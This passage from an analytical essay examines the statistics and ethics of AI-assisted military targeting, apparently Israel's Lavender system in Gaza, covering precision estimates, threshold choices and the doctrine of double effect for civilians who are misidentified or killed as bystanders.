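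The same uncertainty affects precision. The army can hold back some known fighters from the training data and see how many of them the system marks. Suppose it marks 70 per cent of them, and 23,328 people in the whole population. If the population includes 30,000 fighters, 21,000 of the marked people are fighters and precision is 90 per cent. If it includes 25,000, only 17,500 are, and precision is 75 per cent. Software developers face this problem too. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that developers of many positive-unlabeled algorithms use confirmed negative examples to choose between versions, although the method is meant for cases where none are available.

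All this assumes that the listed fighters are a random selection, which is doubtful in Gaza. Israel reportedly did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, so the known militants were probably more senior than the men the army wanted to find. A system trained on commanders may learn how commanders use their phones. If the list is biased, dividing the score by a single number no longer gives the right probability, and even the ranking can be wrong.

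The list may also include people who should not be on it. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) treats such errors as normal in real data. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers. A system trained on their communications will give higher scores to other people who communicate in similar ways, including civilians with no link to Hamas.

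The Skynet slides show how easily this can happen. The analysts began with seven known couriers and assumed that randomly chosen Pakistanis were not targets. To get more examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. After this step, the measured false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent. The improvement may have been real, but some of the new "couriers" may just have been people who travelled a lot and appeared in a report.

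Human Rights Watch says that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a large population. This criticism is fair if an army treats the resulting scores as probabilities, or trusts them without checking who the marked people are. It goes too far as a criticism of the method in general, because a system trained on data with the same gap can still rank people usefully. Medical records, for example, list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but seldom those a patient does not have.

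### What the hand-checked sample could show

A random sample of marked people supplies the information that the training data lack. If staff establish who each person in it really is, the share of fighters is a direct estimate of precision, and they do not need to know how many fighters there are in the population. Abraham's sources said that the staff checked several hundred people. Suppose it was 300, of whom 270 were correctly marked. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

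1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points either way, which puts precision between roughly 87 and 93 per cent. That is a useful result for a modest amount of work. To halve the margin, the staff would have had to check four times as many people.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which names the staff drew. It is calculated as if they judged every name correctly, but they may have relied on the same intelligence that misled the software. If they recognised all the fighters but also accepted half of the civilians as fighters, a list with a true precision of 80 per cent would appear to have 90 per cent. Checking a hundred times as many names would reduce the margin of error but not correct this overestimate.

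The meaning of the accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that the sample showed 90 per cent accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he says that the other 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed many civilians. One of his sources called the boundary vague and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or a former member, falls within it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the decision about which groups are lawful targets from the classification of individuals into those groups. Checkers who test only the classification can find that Lavender correctly identified a ministry clerk as affiliated with Hamas, even though he is a civilian.

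The result of a check at one threshold also does not carry over to a different threshold. In the invented example, a sample from the strict list would show 90 per cent precision, but it could not include any of the 8,432 people whom the looser threshold adds. The army could have checked a new sample each time it moved the threshold, or estimated precision separately for each range of scores. Abraham describes a single check, and nobody has published the threshold the staff used for it.

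Later strikes could have given the army further evidence about its errors. But RUSI found no indication that the army was learning from those strikes, and cited +972's report that it had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If so, the army had little chance of noticing any fall in precision as the war went on.

### The estimate of 3,700 civilians

Several writers have applied the 10 per cent error rate to the whole list of 37,000. Informed Comment (2024) calculated that Lavender could have wrongly identified 3,700 men as Hamas guerrillas, and Andersin's Lieber Institute article says that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The multiplication is correct, and it gives the number of civilians on the list if the whole list was as precise as the sample and if the checkers counted every civilian in the sample, and no one else, as an error.

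The full list may have been less precise than the sample. According to B., the number of names changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. If the staff drew their sample from a shorter list with a stricter threshold, the longer list probably contained a larger share of civilians. At 76 per cent precision, the figure for the looser threshold in the invented example, 37,000 names would include about 9,000 civilians. This is not an estimate for Gaza, because outsiders do not know how quickly Lavender's precision fell as the threshold dropped. If the sample came from the peak list and contained 300 names, the margin of error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 civilians.

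The 10 per cent error rate could be too low or too high, depending on the standard the checkers used. If they counted police officers or ministry staff as correctly marked because they worked for Hamas, the list contained more civilians than that rate implies. If they counted a man as an error whenever they could not confirm his membership, some of the men counted as errors were fighters.

Even if both conditions hold, 3,700 is a count of people on a list, not of deaths. It also leaves out men who died because they were carrying a militant's phone, and the families and neighbours killed alongside the people Lavender marked.

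## The difference between intending harm and foreseeing it

The usual moral defence of attacks that kill bystanders, such as the family and neighbours of a marked man, is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The legal rule of proportionality has a similar structure, and Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, thinks the doctrine was probably its model.

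### The four conditions

The distinction goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Augustine had argued that private people may not kill even to save themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies, but he must not use more violence than he needs.

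Later Catholic writers turned this remark into a general rule. Fleming (2022), in *Jean-Pierre Gury's Sources*, treats the version by Gury, a nineteenth-century Jesuit, as a classic formulation. A version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949 permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
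3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

In war, the first condition requires that the attack be a legitimate act of war, such as bombing an arms factory. The second and third rule out aiming at civilians, and the fourth requires a military gain important enough to justify the deaths of people nearby. An attack must meet all four, so an attacker cannot justify civilian deaths merely by showing that he did not intend them. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor who wants only to relieve the pain of kidney stones still may not give a lethal dose of morphine.

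Traditional Catholic teaching allows no exceptions to the ban on intentionally killing innocent people. Many secular defenders of the doctrine hold the weaker view that intended harm needs a stronger justification than equal harm that is only foreseen.

### The two bombers

Philosophers usually test the doctrine of double effect by comparing two pilots. In the version in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009), both are fighting a just war, and each drops the same bombs on a military facility beside a children's hospital. Both know the explosion will also destroy the hospital, and either attack would win the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy government will surrender out of fear, and he hits the facility only because that makes the biggest explosion. Most people think the tactical bomber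 may drop his bombs if the harm is proportionate, but that the terror bomber may not.

The terror bomber and the tactical bomber cause the same deaths with the same certainty and have the same ultimate end, but the deaths play different roles in their plans. An effect is a means if a person brings it about because it will help him achieve his end. One way to check is to imagine that the effect does not occur. If the children had left the day before, the tactical bomber's plan would still succeed, but the terror bomber's would fail.

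Neither a bomber's feelings nor his certainty that people will die determines whether he intends their deaths. A terror bomber who deeply regrets the deaths of the children still intends them, because his plan depends on them. The tactical bomber may be certain that the children will die, and may even expect their deaths to weaken the enemy's morale, without dropping his bombs for that reason.

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the example leaves out what the pilots believe. If both think that destroying the facility would win the war, the terror bomber has no clear reason to set out to kill children. People may be condemning his gratuitous choice to do so, in which case their reaction is not evidence for the doctrine. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the example. It matters less for real wars, because many military and political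 leaders have sincerely believed that attacking civilians would work better than attacking military targets.

### The problem of closeness

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. He could therefore claim to intend only their apparent deaths and to foresee the real ones. If that defence works, almost nobody intends to kill, so the doctrine of double effect forbids almost nothing.

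Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's older example of the same trick. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the cavers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They might say they want only to blow him to pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, since his death is too close to what they are aiming at. But she admitted it is hard to say how close is close enough.

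A generous standard of closeness also causes trouble for the doctrine's oldest application, self-defence. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at short range. She wants to stop him and knows that the flames will kill him. If killing people is so close to making them seem dead that the bomber cannot intend one without the other, then killing the attacker is probably also too close to stopping him for her to intend only the latter. She would then intend to kill him, which Aquinas did not allow.

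*Plans and their Accomplishment* offers a simpler answer to Bennett, which is that the bomber's chosen way of making the civilians seem dead is to make them dead, so their deaths are his means after all. This seems right about the bomber, who has no other way of producing the appearance. It works less well for the cavers, because blasting the man out of the hole clears the exit whether or not he dies. The paper concedes that more sophisticated cases need a different answer.

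*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) applies the doctrine of double effect to any choice that aims to affect someone in a way that will in fact harm him, even if the agent does not intend his death. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further his own purpose, and the victim is harmed by being involved. Quinn considers this harder to justify than indirect agency, in which the agent has no use for the victim or uses him in a way that does not contribute to the harm. A terror bomber may deny wanting anyone dead, but he cannot deny wanting his bombs to hit the civilians. Quinn finds it especially offensive to presume that another person is available for one's purposes.

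Quinn's definition of direct agency covers too much. In an example of McMahan's, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew involved his uncle in a plan that led to harm, but he did nothing wrong. Quinn had tried to exclude innocent cases by limiting the principle to acts that would violate somebody's rights anyway. Fischer and colleagues answer with the case of Jack, who wants to ask Mary out without an audience and lies to Sam to get him to leave the library. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. The lie violated a minor right of Sam's, so Jack still counts as a direct agent of his death. To exclude Jack's case, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be connected to the victim's involvement, which is the problem of closeness again.

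McMahan's own revision avoids most of these results. It counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends to affect someone in a way he believes is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. The terror bomber believes this about his bombs, but Jack does not believe it about a drive to the coffeehouse, and the nephew knows the risk from lightning is tiny. The revision leaves "high probability" undefined, but it is easier to judge how likely an agent thought a harm was than how close two descriptions of an event are.

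### Judging the act and judging the agent

Other critics think the doctrine is wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb the facility and is told that it depends on what he would intend. She found it absurd that he should decide by "looking inward" when the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the world. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon adapts the example to a prime minister whose commander describes a planned raid. Scanlon thinks the prime minister would ask about the target and the expected deaths, and would not say that whether the raid was permissible depended on the commander's intention.

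Thomson argues that people confuse two questions, whether an act is permissible and whether the person who does it is bad. Suppose a dying patient asks for the only drug that will relieve his great pain, but the drug will also kill him. His doctor hates him and gives him the drug with relish. She is a bad person, but it is permissible for her to give him the drug, and he should not have to wait for a kinder doctor.

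Scanlon then has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. He argues that killing is forbidden unless something justifies an exception. War allows an exception for attacks on military objectives, if the attackers take care and the civilian deaths are proportionate. Killing civilians is not a military objective, even when it would shorten the war, so a terror raid is unjustified whatever its pilots intend. A raid on a factory that would also demoralise the public is permissible only if attacking the factory would be permissible without that effect. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) later described the appeal of double effect as illusory. Wołk objects that the book attacks an absolutist doctrine on which permissibility depends on intention alone. The four conditions do not make intention the only test, although Thomson's objection also applies to the weaker versions.

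McMahan replies that a pilot who has not yet decided anything has no intention to examine. A pilot who already plans to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may bomb for that reason, and the answer is no. McMahan also asks Scanlon why military objectives should be special. Destroying a factory matters only because it helps to win a just war, and frightening the enemy government would help in the same way, with the same number of deaths. Scanlon's rule permits only the first, so it needs a rationale for treating them differently. The doctrine can supply one, because only the terror bomber uses people's deaths.

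The philosopher Holton defends the doctrine differently, by appealing to moral resolutions. During a war or after a terrorist attack, people can talk themselves into policies they would have rejected when calm. They can guard against this by resolving beforehand, for example, never to aim at civilians, even when the calculation seems to favour it.

The dispute matters in practice for scoring systems because the person who sets a threshold, the analyst who approves a name and the officer who orders the strike may all have different reasons. If intention affects permissibility, one of them may act wrongly in a strike while another acts rightly. McMahan accepts this. In his view, a commander may send a skilled pilot to destroy a legitimate target even if the commander knows that the pilot hopes to kill civilians, and only the pilot acts wrongly. On the Thomson and Scanlon view, outsiders can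 judge the strike without knowing anyone's reasons, if they know what the target was, who was likely to die and what the attackers could have done instead. Both sides would reject a plan that makes sense only if civilians die.

### Knowing and intending

Trumbull, an American government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, objects that the doctrine draws a false moral distinction between knowledge and intention. In his view, a person who attacks knowing that innocent civilians will die cannot justify their deaths by saying he was aiming at something else. Whether killing someone is permissible depends on that person's conduct, and an innocent bystander has done nothing to lose his right to life. Trumbull would still keep the legal rule of proportionality. A law against every attack that might incidentally harm civilians would tempt states to widen the class of people they may attack directly,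 and civilians would be worse off.

Joshua Knobe's experiments showed that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If a man diverts it onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, many people may feel that he intended the workman's death, though they would not say so if he had done it to save five people. The death is no more useful to his plan in the first case than in the second. Some of those who call the deaths of families in Gaza intentional, and some of those who call them unintended, may likewise be expressing a judgement they reached on other grounds.

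Still, intending harm and merely foreseeing it lead to different conduct. A tactical bomber who learns that the hospital will be empty on Thursday has a reason to wait until then, while a terror bomber has a reason to strike before then. Over hundreds of strikes, this difference could decide whether many civilians live. Intention therefore matters to the victims, though this does not show that knowingly killing them is acceptable.

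McMahan argues that anyone who denies a moral difference between the two bombers must either permit terror bombing whenever tactical bombing would be permissible, as Bennett was willing to do, or condemn tactical bombing as strongly as terror bombing. Since nearly all modern wars kill innocent bystanders in large numbers, the second choice amounts in practice to pacifism. Trumbull tries to avoid pacifism by allowing harm to civilians who share responsibility for an unjust war, in proportion to their share. But a bomb that hits a block of flats kills the children along with any guilty adults, so few air strikes on towns would pass Trumbull's test.

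### Walzer's second intention

The political theorist Michael Walzer accepted double effect but thought it excused soldiers too easily. In a battle most soldiers are thinking about the enemy, so they can avoid intending civilian deaths without any effort. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer therefore added a second intention. Attackers must also aim to reduce the harm they foresee as far as possible, and must accept some risk or loss themselves in doing so. Free French pilots in the Second World War, for example, bombed factories in occupied France from very low altitude, which was more dangerous for them but made their bombing more accurate and so spared some of the people living nearby.

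Trumbull finds much of Walzer's addition in the legal duty to take precautions, which includes warning civilians when circumstances permit. The law requires "feasible" precautions but does not specify how much an army must sacrifice to spare civilians. Some people think soldiers may reduce their own risks even when doing so kills more civilians than necessary. McMahan replies in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that such a doctrine is not even minimally plausible unless it is limited to soldiers fighting a just war.

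An officer who sets a threshold runs no personal risk, but a higher threshold leaves more fighters free to attack other soldiers in his army, and checking names takes up staff time. A lower threshold endangers bystanders as well as the people the system wrongly marks. In the earlier invented example, the looser threshold added 8,432 people to the list, of whom 5,432 were civilians. If the army bombed each of them at home and killed two relatives every time, 16,864 bystanders would die, including 10,864 relatives of civilians whom the system had mistaken for fighters.

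Someone with Walzer's second intention would want to know this before moving the threshold. He would have staff check a sample of the added names. He might use the looser threshold only to decide whom to watch, and keep a stricter one for strikes, especially strikes on homes. He would also have to let some fighters go, knowing that a few of them would later kill his own side's soldiers. Walzer's requirement does not specify how many such losses are too many, so it cannot determine the threshold by itself. It does rule out lowering the threshold just because superiors want more targets that day, which B. told Abraham had happened.

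### Families killed in strikes on homes

Suppose the officers described the Gaza strikes correctly, and a bomb kills a junior militant at home with his wife and children. The attackers' end is to kill him, and their means is to destroy the house. His family's deaths contribute to neither. If his wife and children had been staying with relatives that night, the strike would have worked just as well. B.'s complaint about the limit of five bystanders supports this reading, because B. treats the family's presence as an obstacle.

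Attackers who strike a man at home because he is easiest to find there are relying on his routine, which would be just as useful to them if he lived alone. His family still comes closer to being part of the plan, since he goes home at night to be with them.

The case would be different if analysts tracked the target's wife's phone to learn when he was home. They would be involving her in their plan, and her death would follow from it, so Quinn's definition might make them direct agents of her death. McMahan's revision would not, because tracking a phone harms nobody until an officer also decides to bomb. McMahan's answer seems better because, although the wife would have an extra complaint about the tracking, she would die in the same way as a neighbour whose phone nobody had tracked.

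The deaths would be a means if someone wanted them in order to frighten other men out of joining Hamas. Attacks on "power targets", which are meant to shock the population, come closer to using deaths this way. But destroying a tower block might shock people even if nobody died in it. Warning the residents and giving them time to leave would be good evidence that the army did not need their deaths.

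A preset casualty limit does not make the deaths intentional. If an officer has permission to kill up to 15 bystanders, the strike can still succeed when none die. A limit can serve Walzer's second intention, to reduce harm to civilians, if it makes officers wait until a target's family has left the house. It works against that intention if officers treat any number of deaths below the limit as already approved and stop looking for ways to kill fewer people.

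The family's deaths are therefore both a side effect and a harm that the attackers chose not to avoid. Traditional statements of double effect cover avoidable harm. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, for example, says that a person who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The army could have waited for the man to leave the house, or used a smaller guided bomb. Waiting takes staff time and may let him disappear. That might be a strong reason to strike at once if the target is a commander about to launch an attack, but it is a much weaker reason if he is a junior man whom the army had not thought worth tracking before the war.

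If the army also chose unguided bombs to conserve expensive guided ones, as Abraham's sources said, it accepted the deaths of families partly to save money, which Walzer's requirement forbids. The army disputes the officers' account. Records of the alternatives that officers considered before these strikes would help settle the dispute, but it would still be unclear how to classify the death of the marked man if he was a civilian, because the attackers were aiming at him.

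## Whether a misidentified person is killed intentionally

A bomber who hits an arms factory and kills people living next door can say he was aiming at the factory. That explanation isn't available to an officer who approves a strike on Christo, because Christo is the target. If Christo only delivers bread to the enemy's base, the officer has killed a civilian he was aiming at, even though he never set out to kill a civilian.

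Simon Frankel Pratt brought double effect into the debate about Lavender, but the philosophers who have come closest to this puzzle wrote about other subjects, such as criminal trials, an avalanche and a demolition site. Their work bears on four ways of classifying Christo's death: as a side effect of a policy, an intended killing under a false description, part of a total that somebody knowingly accepted, and a product of indifference.

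### This man and a fighter

The officer intends to kill a fighter. He also intends to kill Christo, the man in the truck, whom he mistakes for a fighter. If Christo were a fighter, killing him would fulfill both intentions. Because he is not, his death fulfills only the officer's intention to kill the man in the truck.

What a person intends depends on how he thinks of it. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Marcus stabs Cicero so that Tully, a writer, will have less competition, without knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man. An intention to kill Cicero explains the stabbing, but an intention to kill Tully would make it senseless, because Marcus is trying to help Tully. Similarly, the officer's wish to kill a fighter explains the strike, while a wish to kill a man who delivers bread does not. The paper expresses doubt that it makes much sense to speak of intending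 to kill a particular person regardless of how one thinks of him.

Still, an army has to aim at a particular person. If the missile misses the truck, the officer will keep looking for Christo, and killing another fighter would not end the search. It seems fair to say that he intentionally kills Christo but does not intentionally kill a civilian. Both can be true, so the dispute is over which one matters to the doctrine of double effect.

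### Errors as side effects of a policy

A defender of scoring systems might argue that people intend only what serves their plans. The army plans to kill fighters, and killing wrongly marked civilians doesn't advance that plan. With a perfect list, the army would kill just as many fighters and use fewer bombs. The defender concludes that these deaths are side effects, like the deaths of bystanders, and that the doctrine of double effect permits them if the military gain is important enough.

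The usual test for whether a harm is a side effect is to imagine that it does not happen and see whether the plan still works. If the woman in the next flat survives, the strike on Christo has still worked. If Christo survives, the officer will think the strike has failed and may order another, so his death is not a side effect by this test. Those who argue that it is one, because nobody needs the errors, are imagining that Christo is not a civilian rather than that he survives. Hardly any killer needs his victim to be innocent, so the same reasoning would make almost every killing of an innocent person a side effect.

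Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a terror bomber who admits killing people he believed to be innocent but says he was "simply indifferent" to whether they were. His plan to frighten the enemy would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a combatant. Huemer thinks this defence must fail. Defenders of double effect would presumably reply that a person violates the doctrine if he intentionally harms people he has good reason to believe are innocent.

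That reply does not imply that the officer who killed Christo acted wrongly, if he had good reason to believe that Christo was a fighter. Unlike the terror bomber, he would also have called off the strike if he had learned who Christo was. But the reply makes the victim's probable innocence part of the test, and Huemer points out that double effect does not specify how probable it has to be.

In the earlier invented example, an officer working from the strict list has good reason to think that each man on it is a fighter. Lowering the threshold adds 8,432 people, of whom 64 per cent are civilians. An officer who knew this and struck one of the added people would have good reason to believe he was killing a civilian. He would prefer the man to be a fighter, but the reply to the terror bomber would still apply to him.

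### Killing him under a false description

Another argument is that double effect cannot excuse Christo's death. Double effect excuses only harm the attacker does not intend, and the attacker intends to kill the man he has picked out, who is Christo. The attacker's only excuse is that he reasonably mistook Christo for someone he was entitled to kill.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a case of mistaken identity. Fred wants to kill the noisy mammal next door, which he believes is a rat. He puts chlorine gas under the door and kills his neighbour Jennifer, who was making the noise. According to the paper, what Fred did was wrong because the death he brought about in carrying out his plan was Jennifer's. If his ignorance was blameless, he is not to blame for killing her, though he may be to blame for recklessly endangering people.

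This fits Christo's case well, since it allows that the strike wronged him even if the officer is blameless. It also fits the attack on the school in Minab, if the leaked account is right that the planners meant to destroy the building but mistook it for part of a naval base. Whether such a mistake is reasonable depends on how much the attackers did to avoid it. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that attackers planning to kill someone who poses no immediate threat must, except in rare cases, have conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

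Fred was mistaken because he believed something false, but an officer who relies on a well-calibrated confidence score may have no false belief. If the score is 90, he believes there is a one in ten chance that the man is a civilian, and this can be correct even when the man turns out to be one. An officer who acts on correct odds therefore cannot plead error, and needs a justification for risking another person's life.

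*Plans and their Accomplishment* suggests that someone intentionally brings about a result if it is part of what he accomplishes in carrying out his plan and he believed that it might be. If the plan was to kill the man in the truck, the officer intentionally kills a civilian in the one case in ten where the man is a civilian. But by the same definition, a police marksman who was 99.9 per cent sure of his target and shot the wrong person also killed that person intentionally, since he knew that he might be wrong. The definition sets no minimum for how likely the result must seem, so it is too broad to separate careful attackers from careless ones.

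In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely it was that the person was innocent. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, hears on the radio that a sniper is firing on a rally from the building she is about to destroy. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper and blows up the building, but the man was Bruce, holding a camera with a long lens. In another version, she has no telescope and the radio has not told her where the shots are coming from. She blows up the building even though she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper. Lazar holds that she violates Bruce's right to life in both versions but wrongs him more gravely in the second, because she shows him greater disrespect and leaves his survival more to luck. He adds that, at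 least for intentional killing, each further increase in the chance of innocence makes the wrong worse by more than the one before.

So an officer can kill Christo intentionally and wrong him, and the gravity of the wrong can depend on the odds the officer accepted. Lazar counts the odds that the agent sincerely believes. By this measure, an officer who trusts a badly calibrated score of 90 commits a lesser wrong than one who knows that such scores are right only a quarter of the time. This is awkward, because an army could keep its officers' wrongs small by never checking the scores, although the people who decided not to check would have to answer for that decision.

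### A total that somebody accepted in advance

A commander who knows that a tenth of the people on his list are civilians, and orders strikes on a thousand people from that list, expects to hit about a hundred civilians whom the system has misidentified. Because mistakes surprise the people who make them, he cannot call that total a mistake, even if the officer who carried out each strike can call the one death a mistake.

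The philosopher Kelly Weirich (2024) takes this view of Lavender in *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority*, writing that "those who put it in place knew what it would do". The point also applies to targeting without such software. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, drew on the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They found that errors were far more common than officials generally acknowledge, and that some were the predictable and avoidable result of a system that learned little from earlier ones. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State facilitator driving a car with explosives. The drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children in his family, and the Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake". Hathaway and Khan quote Neta Crawford, who writes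 that when harm is frequent and predicted, "we can no longer be surprised and say that such harm was unforeseen."

But foreseeing a harm is still not the same as intending it. A company that makes a rubella vaccine may know that a few patients will die of side effects, and *Plans and their Accomplishment* accepts that it may sell the vaccine if the benefits are large enough. People who run criminal courts know that some innocent people will be convicted. Atiq (2018), in *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, defends punishment by arguing that the absolute ban on knowingly inflicting undeserved harm protects only individuals whom the punisher has identified as undeserving. Knowing that some unidentified people will suffer undeserved harm is a reason against punishing, but the punisher must weigh it against other considerations, such as preventing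 crime. By analogy, a commander who knows only that a tenth of the people on the list are civilians has not violated an absolute ban.

The vaccine comparison is imperfect because the company's plan does not consist in harming anyone. If the commander orders strikes on everyone who scores seven or more, killing Christo is part of carrying out that order. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a closer parallel. A chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The paper denies that she intended the bombing, even if she knew he would choose it, but holds her responsible because the bombing was how her plan succeeded. The commander also gives a general order and may never hear Christo's name.

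The argument from knowledge therefore shows that the commander cannot claim ignorance, so he has to justify the expected number of deaths before the strikes begin, but it does not prove that he intended to kill civilians. It is much weaker against an analyst who approves one name and has never seen the results of the sample.

### Lowering the threshold to fill a quota

Criminal lawyers often rank mental states from most to least culpable. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014) lists them as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The ranking depends on what a person wants, what he believes and what he should have noticed, while indifference concerns how much his beliefs about the danger to others affect what he does. Two commanders may both know that lowering a confidence threshold will expose 5,432 more civilians to attack. One lowers it because fighters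 on the longer list are about to attack a town, and the other because his superiors want more names by the evening.

Someone who gives civilians' lives their proper weight puts civilians in more danger only for a reason comparable in importance to their lives. An empty target list is not in itself such a reason, so a commander who lowers the confidence threshold just to fill the list gives those lives too little weight. He is at fault even if he wants no civilian to die, and even if by luck none does.

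Lazar offers a way to put numbers on this. Allie is certain to profit from demolishing a building and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an innocent person is inside. If she goes ahead, she acts as if avoiding the killing of an innocent person were worth at most 1.25 times her profit. For a target list the gain is uncertain too, because the army gains only if the man is a fighter. If p is the chance that he is one, the strike makes sense only if

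p × value of killing a fighter ≥ (1 − p) × value of sparing a civilian.

An officer who strikes when there is a 90 per cent chance that the target is a fighter can value sparing a civilian up to nine times as much as killing a fighter. Among the 8,432 people whom the looser threshold adds, the chance is 36 per cent. An officer who knows this and strikes them anyway acts as if sparing a civilian were worth at most 0.56 times as much as killing a fighter, who may be junior. Counting the harm to families and neighbours, which this calculation leaves out, would lower both figures. It is hard to see how anyone who accepted the second figure could be taking the danger to civilians seriously.

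B.'s account of lowering the threshold when superiors demanded more targets sounds like a case of this fault. Weirich quotes another Israeli source as saying that "even if an attack is averted, you don't care", because the supply of targets never ended. The source was talking about losing targets, not killing civilians. But if it did not matter whether a particular attack went ahead, it is hard to argue that the attack was worth a serious risk to a civilian.

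One objection is that nobody can infer an attitude from a number. A quota may reflect a real military need, if the general who set it believed that only a fast campaign would stop the enemy from regrouping. An officer who lowers the threshold under orders may hate doing it. Lazar's reply about the officer is that regret does not cancel the disrespect in an action if the person goes ahead anyway. The general's defence requires evidence that he connected the quota to a military aim and weighed that aim against the expected deaths. B.'s uncorroborated account suggests that nobody made that connection or comparison.

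Indifference also does not turn an unintended death into an intended one. Lazar imagines that Allie demolishes a building when the risk is 1 per cent, though she would have done the same at 80 per cent. He counts her willingness to take the higher risk against her character, but not against her act. Similarly, a callous commander may wrong Christo no more than a conscientious one if both choose the same strict threshold.

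### One masked figure and ten hooded men

Suppose a soldier aims at a single masked figure who is 90 per cent likely to be a gunman and otherwise a captive whom the gunmen have dressed like themselves. The soldier shoots, and it was the captive. He intentionally killed the person in front of him. The death was not a side effect of a policy, because there was no policy, and nobody had accepted an expected number of captive deaths, because the most likely outcome was that no captive would die. Whether the soldier was justified depends on whether 90 per cent was enough in the circumstances.

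Now suppose ten hooded men stand in a row. The soldier knows that nine are gunmen and one is a captive, but he cannot tell which one is the captive, and he shoots them all. Each man is 90 per cent likely to be a gunman, as the masked figure was. But the soldier knows from the start that he will kill the captive, so he cannot say afterwards that he made a mistake.

The soldier aims a shot at each of the ten men and expects each shot to kill the man it hits. On McMahan's revision of double effect, this makes him a direct agent of the captive's death as much as of the gunmen's, even if he calls the captive's death a side effect. That claim is more plausible for him than it was for Christo, because he wants nine particular men dead and the captive is only in the way. The captive would be a bystander if he had no hood and died from a grenade thrown at the others.

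*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a similar but stranger case, in which a rich eccentric promises to save a million people from famine if someone goes into his zoo at night and kills the first mammal he sees. The first mammal is the zookeeper. The killer can see that he is human, shoots him anyway, and says he intended only to kill a mammal. The paper concedes that the killer's knowledge need not change his intention, because he would have shot any mammal. It concludes that double effect should forbid bringing about an evil as part of carrying out one's plan, however one describes it to oneself. On this view, if the soldier's plan is to shoot all ten, killing the captive is part of carrying it out, and the number of lives saved could not justify the killing.

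That is a severe result if the nine gunmen are about to kill hundreds of people. Someone who rejects it can argue that shooting all ten is the lesser evil. He would then justify the captive's death by the lives saved, while admitting that the soldier aimed at the captive.

The soldier also can't defend himself by pointing out that each man had only a 10 per cent chance of being the captive. In a variant of the demolition case, Allie knows that Bruce is one of ten people who might be in the building. There is an 80 per cent chance that one of them is there, so the chance of killing Bruce himself is only 8 per cent. Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as much as if he were the only person who could have been inside. But how his principle applies to the hooded men depends on how one divides up the soldier's actions. A single burst from a machine gun is certain to kill an innocent person, while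 each of ten rifle shots has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. It seems odd that the choice of gun should matter so much. We can avoid this problem by judging the soldier's decision to shoot all ten, which is one decision whichever gun he uses.

### The arithmetic of repeated strikes

Suppose instead that the soldier meets ten masked figures on ten separate days, each 90 per cent likely to be a gunman, and shoots them all. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error on one day makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that at least one of the dead is a civilian is

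1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Over fifty strikes it is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 per cent.

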